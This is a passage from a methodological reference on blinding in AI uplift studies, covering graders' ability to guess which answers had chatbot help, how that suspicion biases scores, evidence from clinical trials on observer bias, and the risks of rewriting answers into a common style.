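The easiest improvement is to record why graders made each guess and how confident they were. The spinal cord trial used five options: strong or weaker belief that the patient had real stimulation, strong or weaker belief that the patient had the sham, and "don't know". Petroff and colleagues' heart trial asks patients whether they have definite information or are only assuming. Graders could also copy the phrase that made them suspicious. Someone who doesn't know the arms could then sort the reasons by whether they concern style, such as a plan that looks "too clean", or quality.

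The reasons graders give are useful but not conclusive. Petroff and colleagues found that patients sometimes described guesses or unlikely interpretations as definite information. Graders may also form an impression from a plan's layout and then look for a technical reason to justify it. Some reasons, such as an unrealistic timeline, fit both categories.

Researchers can get more objective evidence by asking a separate panel to guess the arm from passages that earn no points. In the yeast experiment described earlier, the panel might see only the opening of the AI-arm plan, which restates the question, and none of the steps. If the panelists could still identify the arm, they must have relied on style. They would never score the plans, so their suspicions couldn't affect the result.

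This test is hard to set up because the terse control plan has no introduction to show the panel. Leaving that plan out would remove the kind of answer that looks least like a chatbot's work, but researchers could include it as a blank and report the results with and without blanks. Short passages also contain fewer style cues than whole plans, so the graders may have recognized AI help even if the panel did not. If the panel does recognize it, the cues are present, but the graders may still have missed them.

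A third approach uses the guesses graders have already made. If they guess "AI" only because an answer is good, their guesses should not differ between the arms among answers with equal scores. The table below splits the worked example into two score bands. Each set of three numbers gives guesses of "AI arm", "control arm" and "don't know", in that order.

| Score out of 20 | AI-arm answers | Control answers | Belief gap |
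|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | 24, 3, 3 | 5, 3, 2 | 0.25 |
| Below 12 | 4, 3, 3 | 3, 21, 6 | 0.35 |
| All answers | 28, 6, 6 | 8, 24, 8 | 0.475 |

In this invented example, the gap averages 0.30 within the bands, compared with 0.475 overall. Differences in score therefore account for a little over a third of the gap, and graders must have used something else for the rest. That might be style, or it might be differences in quality that the bands are too wide to capture. For example, AI-arm answers in the upper band could average 17 points while control answers average 13.

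Narrower bands would help if the study had enough answers to fill them. A bigger problem is that graders' suspicions may already have changed the scores. If graders took two points off every answer they thought a chatbot had helped with, an AI-arm plan with 12 points would be as good as a control plan with 14, and the comparison would match answers of different quality. The comparison works best with scores from someone who saw only a style-free version of each plan.

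The most direct test changes an answer's style without changing its quality. Researchers take some control answers and ask a model to rewrite them in its usual style without adding, removing or correcting anything. An expert checks that the technical content is the same. Some graders then receive the original and others the rewritten version, mixed in with the study's other answers. If graders guess "AI" for 7 of 10 rewritten answers but only 2 of 10 originals, the style must have caused the difference, because the technical content in each pair is identical.

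The expert's check matters because models tend to improve things without being asked. A model might turn "measure balloons every 10 min" into a sentence that also says how to measure them, which would improve the plan's content as well as its style. The rewritten plans may also have a stronger chatbot style than real AI-arm answers, many of which participants have edited or written themselves. The test shows whether graders respond to style, but researchers still need graders' guesses about real answers to estimate how often graders recognize that style. Researchers should leave the rewritten plans out of the uplift estimate.

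### Should graders guess before or after scoring?

Asking graders to guess the arm before they score an answer may prompt them to look for signs of a chatbot when they would otherwise have gone straight to the rubric. They then have to set aside their written guess while scoring. If they guess afterwards, the score can influence the guess, which is Sackett's objection again.

Trials that compare AI systems with people have asked graders to guess both before and after grading. In the trial by He and colleagues, cardiologists guessed after they finished each scan. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists guessed whether an AI system or a junior radiologist had prepared the material before making their own diagnosis. They were right 26.8% of the time, wrong 24.9% and otherwise unsure. Bang's index was close to zero in both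 trials, so neither order seems to make people much better at recognizing AI. But both trials involved medical images, which offer fewer style cues than several pages of prose. To make the AI's work harder to recognize, He and colleagues also had it mark up only one heartbeat, although it could have marked up all of them.

Guesses made after grading are hard to interpret. In one study, cardiologists reviewed initial measurements made by either AI or a sonographer, then guessed the source. When the measurement came from AI, they changed it by an average of 1.85 percentage points if they were unsure of the source, 3.64 if they guessed "AI" and 3.38 if they guessed "sonographer". Finding a large error may have led them to form an opinion about the source, or having an opinion may have made them more willing to correct the measurement.

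Asking graders to guess the arm after each answer doesn't avoid the problem of suspicion either, because after the first guess they expect the question. It is better for graders to score every answer, and for researchers to lock the scores, before anyone mentions guessing. The graders then go through the answers again to guess the arm. This takes longer, and they may remember which answers they liked, but the request can no longer affect the scores. If RAND's adjudicators had made guesses, they should have done so before their two-day discussion, while their opinions were still independent.

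A study with plenty of graders could randomly assign a few to guess each answer's arm before scoring it. If these graders scored AI-arm answers differently from the rest, the researchers would learn how much asking for a guess affects scores.

Checks before the trial have fewer of these difficulties. Bang prefers rigorous pilot testing to statistical correction afterwards, partly because collecting more data about blinding during a trial may do more harm than good. In an uplift study, a few people could write pilot answers with and without a model, and outside readers could try to tell which answers had help. If the readers could tell easily, the researchers could still change the answer format or the grading plan.

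### A short protocol for an uplift study

The following protocol is this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard. Researchers could preregister it by publishing it before collecting any data.

1. **Pilot the blinding.** Ask at least five outside readers to guess the arm of 20 pilot answers, and revise the answer format if they do well.
2. **Use at least six graders for the trial.** Record how often each one writes with a chatbot. Don't tell them how many answers came from each arm.
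3. **Add rewritten control answers.** Rewrite about a quarter of the control answers in a model's style, have an expert check that the content is unchanged, and give each grader only one version of any answer.
4. **Finish scoring first.** Each grader scores every assigned answer alone. Lock the scores before asking for guesses or allowing any discussion.
5. **Collect the guesses.** For each answer, graders choose "AI arm", "control arm" or "don't know", and those who don't know say which way they lean. They also rate their confidence and copy the passage that influenced them most.
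6. **Ask a separate panel.** Have at least six people who will never score the answers guess the arm from passages that earn no points.
7. **Report the results in full.** Publish the table of guesses for each arm and each grader, both Bang indices, and the belief gap overall and within bands of equal score. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling both graders and answers.
8. **Decide in advance what the results will mean.** State the largest belief gap that the study could tolerate without changing its conclusion. Say that blinding held only if the whole confidence interval is below that figure, and blame style only if the panel or the rewritten answers point to it.

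## How much can a grader's guess change the scores?

A grader's suspicions bias an uplift estimate only if they change one arm's average score more than the other's. The size of the bias depends on the belief gap, which researchers can estimate from graders' guesses, and the belief effect, which is much harder to measure.

### From guesses to points

Call the belief effect *d*. It is positive if graders give more points to answers they think had AI help, and negative if they give fewer. Suppose a grader who is sure that an answer had help changes its score by *d*, and a grader who has no idea changes it by half as much. The average score in either arm is then:

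average score = average with no suspicion + *d* × average belief

The average with no suspicion already includes whatever the answers earn for their content and layout. Subtracting the control arm's average from the AI arm's gives:

measured uplift = uplift with no suspicion + *d* × belief gap

The last term is the bias.

The belief gap is the mean of the two arms' Bang's indices. In the AI arm, let *x* be the share of "AI arm" guesses and *y* the share of "control arm" guesses. A "don't know" counts as half, so the average belief is *x* + (1 − *x* − *y*)/2 = (1 + *x* − *y*)/2. Bang's index for the AI arm is *x* − *y*, so this average equals (1 + index)/2. In the control arm the correct guess is "control arm", so the average belief is (1 − index)/2, using that arm's index. The first average minus the second is half the sum of the two indices.

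The indices of 0.55 and 0.40 from the earlier worked example give a belief gap of 0.475. If *d* is half a point on a ten-point scale, the bias is 0.5 × 0.475, or about 0.24 points.

A bias of that size would account for almost all of the 0.25-point gain in accuracy that OpenAI measured for students, and about a quarter of the 0.88-point gain for experts. If *d* were minus half a point instead, the students' true gain would be 0.49, nearly double the measured one, and the experts' would be 1.12. This calculation is only an illustration, because OpenAI did not report any guesses by its graders. The belief gap comes from an invented example, and the half point is an assumption.

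The table shows the bias for other values, in points on the same scale. A negative *d* gives the same figures with a minus sign.

| How well graders recognize the arm | Belief gap | *d* = 0.25 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They recognize 60% of answers in each arm | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Worked example | 0.475 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| They recognize 80% of answers in each arm | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
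| They know the arm | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The gap can also be negative. The data librarians described earlier suspected 14% of GPT-4.1's plans and 33% of the human ones, a gap of −0.19. If graders like these took half a point off every answer they suspected, they would penalize the control arm more, and the study would overstate uplift by about 0.1 points.

In a small trial, luck matters more than a bias of this size. If each participant gets one score, and scores have a standard deviation of two points, the standard error of the uplift estimate is about 0.9 points with ten people per arm. It falls to 0.24 only with about 140 people per arm. But luck is as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it, and researchers report the size of this error in a confidence interval, which doesn't account for bias from graders' suspicions.

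Graders' suspicion can shrink the difference between the arms while barely changing the uplift ratio. In Anthropic's Opus 4 trial, the AI arm averaged 63% and the control arm 25%. Suppose graders took five percentage points off any answer they were sure had AI help, and proportionally less when they were less sure. Suppose also that, as in the worked example, their average belief that an answer had AI help was 0.775 for the AI arm and 0.30 for the control arm. Without suspicion, the averages would have been 66.9% and 26.5%. The difference between the arms would have been 2.4 points larger, but the ratio would still have been about 2.5, because the penalty lowered both averages by nearly the same proportion. If graders had never suspected the control arm, the ratio without suspicion would have been about 2.7, close to the 2.8 that Anthropic treated as its limit.

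### When the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that *d* is the same in both arms, but it may not be. A grader who suspects a chatbot may stop giving the writer the benefit of the doubt on vague steps, which are probably more common in terse control answers. Suppose suspicion lowers the score of an AI-arm answer by half a point and that of a control answer by a full point. With the beliefs in the worked example, the average score falls by 0.39 points in the AI arm and 0.30 in the control arm. The bias is then −0.09 points, much smaller than the −0.24 that a half-point penalty in both arms would cause.

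It also assumes that graders form their belief before they score. If high scores prompted some of the "AI arm" guesses, as in Sackett's objection, multiplying the whole belief gap by *d* overstates the bias. Among answers with similar scores, the average gap is 0.30. With that gap, a *d* of half a point would shift the result by 0.15 points instead of 0.24.

Counting "don't know" as half belief matters less. If only graders who guessed "AI arm" changed their scores, the relevant gap would be 28/40 − 8/40 = 0.50, and the bias would be 0.25 points, almost the same as before.

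Finally, *d* is an average over graders who may react in opposite ways. For example, four graders might have personal belief effects of +1, +0.5, −0.5 and −1. If all four scored every answer and suspected the same ones, their effects would cancel out on average, but a study that used only one of them could be off by almost half a point in either direction. One virologist did the original scoring in OpenAI's study, so the relevant *d* there was largely that person's.

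### What happens when readers know who wrote a text

Akpinar and colleagues came close to measuring *d* directly in an experiment on machine learning abstracts. One group was the 33 readers who struggled to recognize AI-written abstracts. The researchers truthfully told a second group, 36 readers chosen at random, whether each abstract was written by a person, edited by a model, or written entirely by a model.

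Readers rated their agreement with statements such as "The abstract uses clear language" on a scale from −2 to 2. The researchers grouped the statements into five measures: trust, clarity, comprehensiveness, engagement and conciseness. The table shows the average of the five measures.

| Abstract | Source hidden | Source disclosed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.56 | 0.89 | +0.33 |
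| AI-edited | 0.52 | 0.91 | +0.39 |
| AI-written | 0.61 | 0.72 | +0.11 |

Disclosure raised ratings for every kind of abstract, but it raised them least for the AI-written ones. Telling raters that a model, rather than a person, wrote an abstract lowered its rating by about 0.23 points, which is a *d* of about −0.5 points when rescaled to a 1 to 10 scale. Telling them that a model had only edited the abstract did not lower its rating.

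This estimate is very rough. Only 30 to 39 readers rated each kind of abstract in each condition, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also never mislabeled a text. Readers who knew that a model wrote an abstract may have looked for the faults they expected and found real ones, such as technical vocabulary with few concrete results. Finally, the ratings measure general impressions, and a grader with a detailed rubric has less freedom to let a guess change the score.

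The readers who had to guess rated abstracts they took for AI-edited lower than those they took for human-written on all five measures, by an average of 0.22 points, again about half a point on a ten-point scale. But they rated abstracts they took for entirely AI-written almost the same overall as supposedly human ones, with slightly higher scores for trust and clarity and lower scores for conciseness, though they made only ten such guesses. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have inferred the author from the quality of the text, in which case these differences are weak evidence of how belief affects scores.

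In most other experiments, an AI label lowered people's opinions. According to Akpinar and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues found that readers rated identical texts far more positively when they were labeled "Human" than when they were labeled "AI". Parshakov and colleagues found that people preferred AI-written answers when the source was hidden, but less strongly once they knew it. Across 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less after learning that person had used AI.

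In a study by Rae, also described by Akpinar and colleagues, an AI label didn't change how much readers trusted the quality of the content, but readers considered its creator less qualified and thought less effort had gone into it. An uplift grader could similarly think less of a participant who seems to have copied from a chatbot and still award every point the rubric allows.

### Would suspicion raise or lower a score?

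These experiments suggest that *d* is more likely to be negative than positive, but graders in misuse studies may react differently from people who read abstracts or advertisements. Someone who reads for pleasure or information may feel cheated by AI text, whereas a biosecurity expert's task is to decide whether a plan would work.

Graders who look harder for errors in a plan they suspect had AI help may find real ones that they would have missed in other plans. They might then sincerely deny any bias, but the comparison between the arms would still be unfair.

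Other graders may trust the model more than they trust a novice, or may expect AI-assisted plans to be dangerous because the study is meant to test whether they are. A grader who expects danger may read an ambiguous instruction in whichever way would work, but give the same instruction less credit in a plan that seems to come from an amateur.

Suspicion can also change what a reader pays attention to. In the comments that Akpinar and colleagues collected, readers who didn't know the source often looked for stylistic signs of a model, while readers who knew it wrote more about evidence and usefulness. A grader who is wondering who wrote each answer may read the science less carefully in both arms. That would make scores noisier, but it would bias the uplift estimate only if it affected one arm more than the other.

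A preference for AI-assisted work is easier to predict in AI graders, though it may have little to do with whether they believe an answer had AI help. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 scored students' AI-assisted research proposals higher than others, although human reviewers rated the two kinds about equally.

### Trials with two assessors for the same patients

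Medicine has better evidence about how knowing a patient's treatment affects an assessor's judgment, because in some trials one assessor knew each patient's treatment and another did not. Both assessed the same patients, so comparing their assessments shows the effect of that knowledge.

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. The researchers compared the assessors' results using odds ratios, which divide the odds of a bad outcome with the experimental treatment by the odds without it, so a ratio below 1 favors the treatment. On average, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which the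 researchers describe as an exaggeration of 36%. For instance, if blinded assessors found that a treatment halved the odds of failure, unblinded assessors would typically have found that it cut them by about two thirds.

The unblinded assessors were more lenient than the blinded assessors toward both groups, recording 35% fewer failures among treated patients and 18% fewer among control patients. Leniency does little harm if it affects both groups equally, because it largely cancels out in the comparison. The bias came from the extra leniency toward the treated group. An uplift study would be biased in the same way if its graders were lenient with every answer but more lenient with those they thought a chatbot had helped with.

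Very few changed judgments were enough to cause the bias. In the median trial, reclassifying 2.5 patients, or 3% of those assessed, would have removed the difference between the two kinds of assessor. In the median trial with data on agreement, the two kinds of assessor agreed on 78% of patients. So agreement between two graders on most scores in an uplift study doesn't show that the scores are unbiased, especially if both graders could recognize AI help.

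The direction of the bias also depended on what was being compared. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014) reviewed trials that measured the time until an event, such as a fracture healing. In seven trials that compared an experimental treatment with a standard control, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 27%. But in four eye infection trials that compared a new oral version of a drug with the usual intravenous version, they understated the oral version's benefit by a similar amount, though that result was less certain. The assessors may have expected the intravenous drug to work better, and people who grade AI-assisted plans could likewise expect them to be either better or worse.

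A third review by the same group covered outcomes scored on a scale, which most resemble an uplift grader's scores. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that this review found an exaggeration of 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40). Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, report that the three reviews found exaggerations of 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome.

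The percentages are hard to apply to uplift studies because they depend on how well the treatment worked. A bias of 0.23 standard deviations is 46% of a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations, but 23% of a true effect of 1 standard deviation. The standard-deviation figure is more useful here because we can use it as a value for *d*. If uplift scores have a standard deviation of two points on a ten-point scale, a bias of 0.23 standard deviations gives a *d* of 0.46 points.

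That is close to the half point implied by Akpinar and colleagues' experiment, but in the opposite direction. Both estimates are so uncertain that their similar size may be a coincidence. Still, half a point seems a reasonable starting assumption, as long as researchers consider both directions. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average as a simple correction factor, because assessors' expectations vary so much from trial to trial. Across their 21 trials, the ratio between the two odds ratios ranged from 0.02 to 14.4.

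### Why a larger study found no average difference

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, including Hróbjartsson, were surprised to find a very different result in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020). They compared trials with and without blinded outcome assessors within the same meta-analysis, which combines the results of similar trials. Across 46 meta-analyses of subjective outcomes, covering 397 trials, the odds ratio in trials without blinded assessors was 1.01 times the one in trials with them (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18). A figure below 1 would have meant that unblinded trials exaggerated the benefit. The effect of blinding was also not clearly larger when outcomes were more subjective.

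The two results can both be right because they come from different comparisons. Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two assessments of mostly the same patients. Moustgaard and colleagues compared different trials, which may also differ in patients, methods and how closely patients followed the treatment. They note that trials designed to resemble everyday care might be less likely to use blinding and also find smaller benefits. That would hide some or all of the exaggeration caused by unblinded assessors.

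Another explanation is that some of the blinded assessors may have worked out who got the treatment. If assessors in nominally blinded trials had a belief gap of 0.475, like the graders in the worked example, and those in open trials had a gap of 1, comparing the two kinds of trial would show only 0.525 of *d*, or about half. Trial reports that call their assessors blind rarely give enough information to rule this out. Misclassifying trials as blinded or unblinded would shrink the difference further.

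The choice of trials may matter too. Moustgaard and colleagues could use only meta-analyses that contained both blinded and unblinded trials. This leaves out subjects where researchers consider blinding so important that every trial uses it, and those may be the subjects where a lack of blinding would cause the most bias. Single trials with both blinded and unblinded assessors are rare, though, and nobody knows how far their results apply to other trials.

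The two results also conflict less than their averages suggest. Moustgaard and colleagues' interval, 0.86 to 1.18, overlaps with the earlier review's, 0.43 to 0.96, so both are consistent with an exaggeration of the odds ratio by 4% to 14%. For outcomes measured on a scale, Moustgaard and colleagues' interval includes an exaggeration of up to 0.22 standard deviations, and the earlier review's starts at 0.06. A true average of 0.15, for example, would fit both results and imply a *d* of 0.3 points in the ten-point example.

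A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, concluded that trials without blinded assessors may overestimate benefits. The evidence was of low certainty for comparisons between trials, but of moderate certainty for comparisons within trials on yes-or-no outcomes. The within-trial evidence should also get more weight for uplift studies, because the belief effect is the change in an answer's score when only the grader's belief changes. But Moustgaard and colleagues' result is a good reason not to assume that every unblinded grader will be badly biased, though they still recommend blinding wherever it is feasible.

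### From knowing the arm to suspecting it

An assessor in an open trial knows who had the treatment, so the belief gap is 1. A grader in an uplift study can only guess from style cues and will sometimes be wrong, so the gap is smaller. If the clinical figure of 0.23 standard deviations applied to uplift graders, a belief gap of 0.475 would reduce it to about 0.11, or 0.22 points on the ten-point scale. If graders recognized only 60% of the answers in each arm, the bias would be less than 0.1 points.

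Graders who know for certain which answers had AI help are therefore close to a worst case for the average result. Graders who are only fairly sure may also act on their suspicion less than the formula assumes. In an open medical trial, the assessor may be a doctor who treated the patients and hopes they have recovered. An uplift grader usually sees only a document, and so has less reason to want a particular participant to do well.

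A vague suspicion can sometimes bias scores more than being told the arm. A grader who has been told knows that bias is possible and may try to compensate for it, but a grader with a vague feeling that a plan "sounds like ChatGPT" may never notice that the feeling has affected the score. That grader might also answer "don't know" when asked about the arm, which would make the belief gap look smaller than it was during scoring.

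The clinical figure may be too low. If the blinded assessors in those trials partly guessed the treatments, the comparison captured only part of *d*. For example, if the belief gap among the blinded assessors was 0.2, the true *d* would be about 0.29 standard deviations rather than the observed 0.23.

### Which rubric items leave room for bias

A grader's belief can change a score only where the rubric leaves the grader something to decide. In the yeast experiment, one item might award a point if the plan includes bottles without yeast. A grader who suspects the writer used a chatbot will still see the bottles and award the point. Another item might award up to five points for how likely the plan is to give a clear answer. The grader then has to imagine someone carrying out the plan and filling in whatever it leaves out, and the grader's opinion of the writer can easily affect what they imagine.

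Suppose, for illustration, that a grader's belief that an answer had AI help changes its score by 1% of the available marks on items that name a step and by 10% on overall judgments. If a 20-point rubric contained only named steps, *d* would be 0.2 points, and a belief gap of 0.475 would produce a bias of about 0.1 points. If it contained only overall judgments, *d* would be 2 points and the same gap would produce a bias of nearly 1 point.

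The clinical evidence for this difference is fairly weak. In Hróbjartsson and colleagues' 2012 review, unblinded assessors exaggerated odds ratios by 45% in trials with clearly subjective outcomes and by 7% in trials with moderately subjective ones. That trend could have been due to chance, however, and Moustgaard and colleagues found no such pattern. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* still describes assessor-rated measures as arguably the most open to bias, because the ratings are subjective. Chen and colleagues' findings are consistent with this view, since their AI grader's preference for AI-assisted proposals was largest on "broad applicability", which cannot be scored against a list of required steps.

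Most real rubric items fall between a named step and an overall judgment. Even for an item as simple as "States how often to measure the balloons," a grader has to decide whether "regularly" is good enough. An item about whether a participant chose a suitable method leaves even more room for judgment, because the grader may not have seen that method before. Items like these will be common in any rubric designed to give credit for unexpected but workable plans.

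Graders make similar decisions when they count critical failures. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview protocol trial, each protocol could have up to 18 failures. If suspicion changed 3% of those decisions, all in the same direction, an arm's average would move by about 0.5 failures. That is over a fifth of the 2.3-failure difference between the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 groups.

Rubrics in which some items depend on others, such as OpenAI's accuracy rubric, can make the effect larger. Suppose a preliminary step is worth one point and three later points depend on it. If a suspicious grader decides that a vague sentence doesn't count as the preliminary step, the answer loses four points. It would lose only one if the grader scored each step separately.

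## Can answers be rewritten so that graders cannot tell?

Style normalization means rewriting or reformatting the answers from every arm into one common style before grading. If it works, graders have fewer cues to guess from, so the belief gap shrinks. It should also reduce the direct effect of style on scores, because a grader can't reward one plan for its headings if every plan has the same ones. It is hard, though, to change an answer's style without also changing what it proposes.

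A full procedure has five steps. Researchers give all participants the same template and word limit, strip the formatting from the finished answers, have one model rewrite every answer using the same prompt, check that the rewrites kept the original content, and then test whether readers can still guess which study arm each answer came from.

### A template and a word limit

A template sets the headings and their order before participants start, so both arms hand in documents with the same structure. For the yeast experiment described earlier, the headings might be "Materials", "Steps", "Measurements" and "Analysis". The terse control plan would then have headings too, and the AI-arm plan could no longer open by restating the question.

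Headings can also give participants ideas. If the template had a section called "Bottles without yeast", participants in the control arm would think of including them, and the study could no longer measure whether the model supplies that idea. The headings should name parts that any plan has, not items from the rubric.

Some participants will leave a section blank, which may suggest which arm they were in. *SGHA* (2026) describes a shared template for comparing research problems proposed by different AI systems, in which any field a system did not produce stays marked as not provided. An uplift study should mark blank sections the same way. Filling them in would hide the cue, but it would also give participants credit for work they didn't do.

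A word limit reduces differences in length, which a rewriting model can't safely remove later because it would have to cut or pad answers. But the limit can also hide real uplift. Suppose each rubric item takes about 25 words to cover, and people in the AI arm know enough to cover 16 items while people in the control arm can cover 10. Without a limit, the uplift is six items. With a limit of 300 words, nobody can cover more than 12, and the measured uplift falls to two. In OpenAI's study, participants with GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant details, so a tight limit would probably have reduced both length and detail. Researchers can use a pilot to find a limit that few people in either arm reach, then report how many reached it in the trial.

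### Rewriting every answer in every arm

Next, a program converts all the answers to plain text by the same rules, because even punctuation marks and leftover markup can be a cue. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes a similar clean-up, which changed 46.2% of AI-rewritten abstracts but only 17.1% of human ones. With equal numbers of each, a reader who guessed "AI" whenever a text contained the affected characters, and used no other cue, would be right about 65% of the time. Some of the difference arose because publishers had already simplified the human abstracts, so it might be smaller among participants who all type into the same box. The program can remove bold type, but it must keep formatting that carries meaning, such as list numbers, which may be all that shows the order of the steps.

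A single model then rewrites every answer, using the same prompt and a separate conversation for each. The researchers should then run the clean-up again, because the rewriting model adds its own typography. It may also add text that isn't part of the answer. Some of the AI-rewritten abstracts began with phrases like "Here is a rewritten version:" or ended with a word count.

Graders could still tell the arms apart if only the control answers were rewritten because the AI-arm answers were already polished. The control answers would all share the rewriting model's habits, while the AI-arm answers would still be a mixture of participants' own writing and that of whatever models they had used. A grader who noticed that half the plans began each step in the same way could use that to sort the answers by arm. Any mistakes or improvements that the rewriting model introduced would also affect only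 the control arm.

Liu and colleagues tried a mild version of this one-sided approach. They had ChatGPT correct only the human physics proposals, and human reviewers still recognized over 70% of the human proposals and over 70% of the AI ones. Many of the remaining cues were unrelated to grammar. The AI reviewers pointed to standard risk-reduction steps and generic products such as a "public white paper" in the AI proposals. They noticed specific ranges for physical quantities in the human ones, and plans to test a method on simulated data before using real data.

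When a model has rewritten every answer, they may all sound as if a chatbot wrote them. Graders may penalize that style, but a penalty that falls equally on both arms largely cancels out. It is still sensible to tell graders that a model has rewritten all the answers, so that they don't treat the style as evidence about any one participant.

### How researchers disguised 130 research ideas

The first full example of the procedure is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), in which 49 natural language processing researchers each wrote one research idea. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics, and the study used two sets of 49, one chosen by the system's ranking and one by an author. Seventeen ideas were in both AI sets, so there were 130 different ideas, including the human ones. Seventy-nine experts reviewed the ideas without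 knowing where they came from.

The human writers and the AI system received the same instructions, the same worked example and the same seven-part template, which ran from a title to a fallback plan. A model then edited all the ideas into one style. The prompt allowed it to change only formatting and wording, such as replacing informal phrases with more academic ones, and required it to keep every example, data source and clarification in brackets. The one deliberate exception was that the model updated any mention of an older version of Claude or LLaMA to the latest version. That does little harm in a proposal for a computing experiment, but the equivalent edit to a laboratory protocol would replace a participant's outdated equipment with something better and hide a real weakness in the plan.

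The first author compared every rewritten human proposal with its original to make sure nothing was missing. Then, in a small test, experts tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones and were right 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

Researchers running an uplift study would want this result, but Si and colleagues describe the test in a single sentence and don't report the number of judgments or the experts' accuracy on unedited ideas. If the experts got 10 of 20 judgments right, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. If they got 50 of 100 right, the range would be about 40% to 60%.

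The experts could also have used at least one cue, the length of the ideas. Despite the shared template, the human ideas averaged 902 words and the system's top-ranked ideas 1,186, and the rewriting prompt left little room to change the lengths. If lengths in both groups follow a bell curve, a reader who attributed every idea of more than about 1,040 words to AI would be right roughly 72% of the time. The experts may not have thought of this, or may have seen too few ideas to learn it. A grader who reads dozens of answers to the same task has a better chance of noticing the difference.

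Reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. The rewriting makes it harder to attribute that gap to polish. The reviewers' comments also show differences that no editor could remove without changing the ideas. AI ideas were often vague about how to carry out a step, while human ideas tended to build on familiar methods and datasets.

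An uplift study would need a stricter content check than this one. The author checked the human proposals but did not report checking the AI ones, and knew which proposals were human. In an uplift study, someone who does not grade any of the answers should compare the two versions of every answer in both arms, without seeing the arm labels.

### When a caveat identifies its source

*ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) controlled the form of answers more tightly. It compared four AI systems that each proposed an idea for each of the same 100 research problems, and automated judges ranked the proposals. Every proposal had a title, a "Motivation" section of 259 to 330 words and a "Method" section of 449 to 866 words, with the ranges taken from published papers. Each method also had to include equations and explain them, so that a judge wouldn't favor a proposal merely for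 looking technical.

When Zhao and colleagues' own system couldn't settle a detail without guessing, it left a note saying that the author would have to decide. None of the other systems did this, so the notes showed which system had written the text, and the researchers deleted them before judging. In a pilot with five problems, the system ranked about one place lower with the notes left in, which put it behind Claude Opus 4.8 working from a single prompt. Deleting the notes restored its lead.

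The notes may have been more than a matter of style. A plan with an open question is less complete than one without, so a judge could reasonably rank it lower, and deleting the note makes the plan look more finished than it is. The deletion could also have had a large effect on the main result, since one place was worth a point on the judges' four-point scale and the system won by 1.3 points. The researchers had built the system that benefited, and they chose the rule after the pilot had shown which way it would move the ranking.

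Uplift studies will face the same choice. A novice in the control arm may write "not sure if 30 or 35 is better", while someone with a chatbot may copy its confident answer. Graders might guess the arm from the doubt, but the doubt is also part of what the participant knows. Researchers could reasonably delete remarks about how the answer was written, such as "ChatGPT suggested this", and keep any doubt that would matter to a person following the plan. They should write down this rule before they see any scores.

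### Rewriting can change what an answer proposes

Models often change more than they should when they edit text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models edit 86 student essays written in 2021 about self-driving cars, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. Even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns.

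In some essays the argument changed too. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the disadvantages, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A model that was supposed to correct only the grammar reversed the first claim, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also deleted "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

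These results may overstate the danger for a well-run study. The models were smaller than today's best, and they also received an expert's comments on how to improve each essay, which encouraged changes beyond grammar. But researchers can't assume that a better model makes no such mistakes, because one altered quantity in a protocol can decide the score. If a rewritten yeast plan says 80 °C where the participant wrote 30 °C, the yeast will die, and the grader will rightly fail the plan.

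Changes in certainty are more common and harder to spot. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase scientific findings one sentence at a time. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases changed the degree of certainty. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced these changes but did not eliminate them. Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse for sentences from X-ray reports. One Claude model had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. If a rewritten answer fails the content check, it is therefore better to start again from the original than to have the model revise its rewrite.

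The certainty figures are uncertain because another AI model did most of the judging and people often disagreed about the same pairs of sentences. Certainty still matters for grading, because a grader may give less credit for "the gas might leak around the balloon" than for "the gas leaks around the balloon", and participants without a model may hedge more.

Rewriting can also repair errors. If a participant writes "500 g of yeast per bottle", a helpful model may change it to 5 g. Suppose control plans contain six errors on average and AI-arm plans three, and the rewriting model fixes a third of the errors in each arm. The averages fall to four and two, and the uplift shrinks from three errors to two. Terse notes need more rewriting than polished paragraphs, so the model will probably drop more details and introduce more mistakes in the control arm. Researchers should count the changes separately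 for each arm.

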